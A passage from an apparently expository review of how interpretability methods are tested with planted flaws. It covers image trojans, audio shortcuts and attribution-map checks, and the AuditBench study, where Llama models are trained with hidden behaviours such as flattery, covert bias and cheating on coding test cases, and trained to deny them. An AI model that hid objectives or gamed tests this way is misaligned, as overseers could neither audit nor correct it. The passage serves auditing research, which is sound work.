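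Software can help by suggesting features to check. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses them as TCAV concepts, but its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the segments of sound recordings that best explained a classifier's decisions, had audio-language models describe them and had a language model list the recurring themes. This revealed planted shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause. A user would not need to suspect laughter in advance, though someone would still have to recognise it as a shortcut.

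### Recovering triggers from an ImageNet classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify the planted feature itself. They planted 12 trojans, which are learned links between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of jellybeans, and four were ordinary objects already in the photographs, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". On new images, the patches worked 92% to 98% of the time and the styles 82% to 100%, but the ordinary objects only 31% to 43%.

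Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured the correlation between each attribution map and the patch's location in 100 images, on both ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Only occlusion, which slides a blank square over the picture and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, but not by much. Occlusion suits a compact patch well, but Casper and colleagues warn that it performs poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features.

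They then tested nine feature synthesis tools, which need no image containing the trigger. Most generate a picture or patch and adjust it until the network strongly favours a chosen class. If the network links forks with cicadas, a picture optimised for "cicada" may start to look like a fork. One of the researchers' two new tools searches a collection of natural images for patches with a similar effect.

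One thousand people looked at the results, 100 for each of the nine tools and 100 for all nine together. For every trojan, they tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool brought the average success rate above 50%, and none worked for the style triggers. Showing people the output of all nine tools worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin. People also did better than CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which Casper and colleagues had tried as an automatic substitute.

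The researchers conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution methods. The tools need less information, but the comparison is indirect. The researchers scored attribution maps by comparing them with a mask, without showing them to people, and scored synthesised pictures by people's answers. The human test was also easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the researchers had set the tools to examine the correct class out of 1,000 and always included the correct trigger among the eight options. Networks also tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

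### Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers now use the same design for language models, with a planted behaviour instead of a planted object. In Marks and colleagues' (2025) experiment, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward signal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench* so that they could repeat the test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained all of them not to admit it. They told the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, that the model had a planted behaviour but not which one. A run succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings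 for the target model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models, but on the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. As with image networks, researchers also need to check that the planted behaviour is present. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all their models showed the behaviour more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via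 Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models and found that only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the comparison model, Qwen3-14B.

### Correctness tests as a first filter

Researchers who use masks can reply that they never meant masks to replace user studies. If a method's maps don't depend on the network, they can't help anyone find a flaw in it, and researchers can test for this by computer before recruiting participants. Filtering out such methods first may save little money, since *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) puts the cost of its user study at about \$50 per test scenario. A better reason to filter is that uninformative explanations made participants in that study worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than they were with no explanation.

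He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, tried using correctness tests as a filter. One of their tests gradually trains a network to respond to a planted trigger and saves copies during training. As the network becomes more likely to give the trigger's class, a faithful map should cover more of the trigger. In their example, the correlation between that likelihood and the map's coverage of the trigger was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME.

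He and colleagues then trained a network on aeroplanes at the coast and cats in bedrooms. A combination of Integrated Gradients and squared SmoothGrad scored better on their tests than ordinary Integrated Gradients, and its maps matched the background mask much better (0.81 against 0.25). They take this as evidence that the tests help users choose a method for debugging. But they checked the choice against another mask, not with users, and that mask is only partly right. When they swapped the backgrounds, the network's prediction followed the background in about 65% of the pictures, so the objects evidently mattered in many of the rest. Ordinary Integrated Gradients highlighted both the sky and the aeroplane, which may have been correct for some images.

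The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues gives a reason not to use such scores to choose the best method. Of the 15 methods it compared with the ideal background map, Integrated Gradients had the highest similarity, 0.70, while SmoothGrad had 0.63 and the plain gradient 0.62. Yet participants rated the flawed network below the sound one when they used SmoothGrad or the plain gradient, but not when they used Integrated Gradients. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers three methods and the similarity scores came from a network that distinguished birds from dogs, while the ratings came from one that identified dog breeds. It does show that a slightly lower mask score is a poor reason to leave a method out of a user study.

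The choice of filter also matters. In the 2022 study, Guided Backpropagation would have ranked first in a test based only on the known tag, even though it had the highest false-alarm score for hand X-rays. TCAV was the only explanation that led informed participants to reject the flawed network, but a test based on masks could not have scored it because it doesn't produce a map.

AuditBench shows that preliminary tests can mislead when they ignore false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues used quick automatic tests to tune their tools before running the full agent. One tool changed a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, and they set the tool's strength partly by how often the model's answers gave evidence of the planted behaviour. When the agent used this tool, its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and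 the agent investigated those instead.
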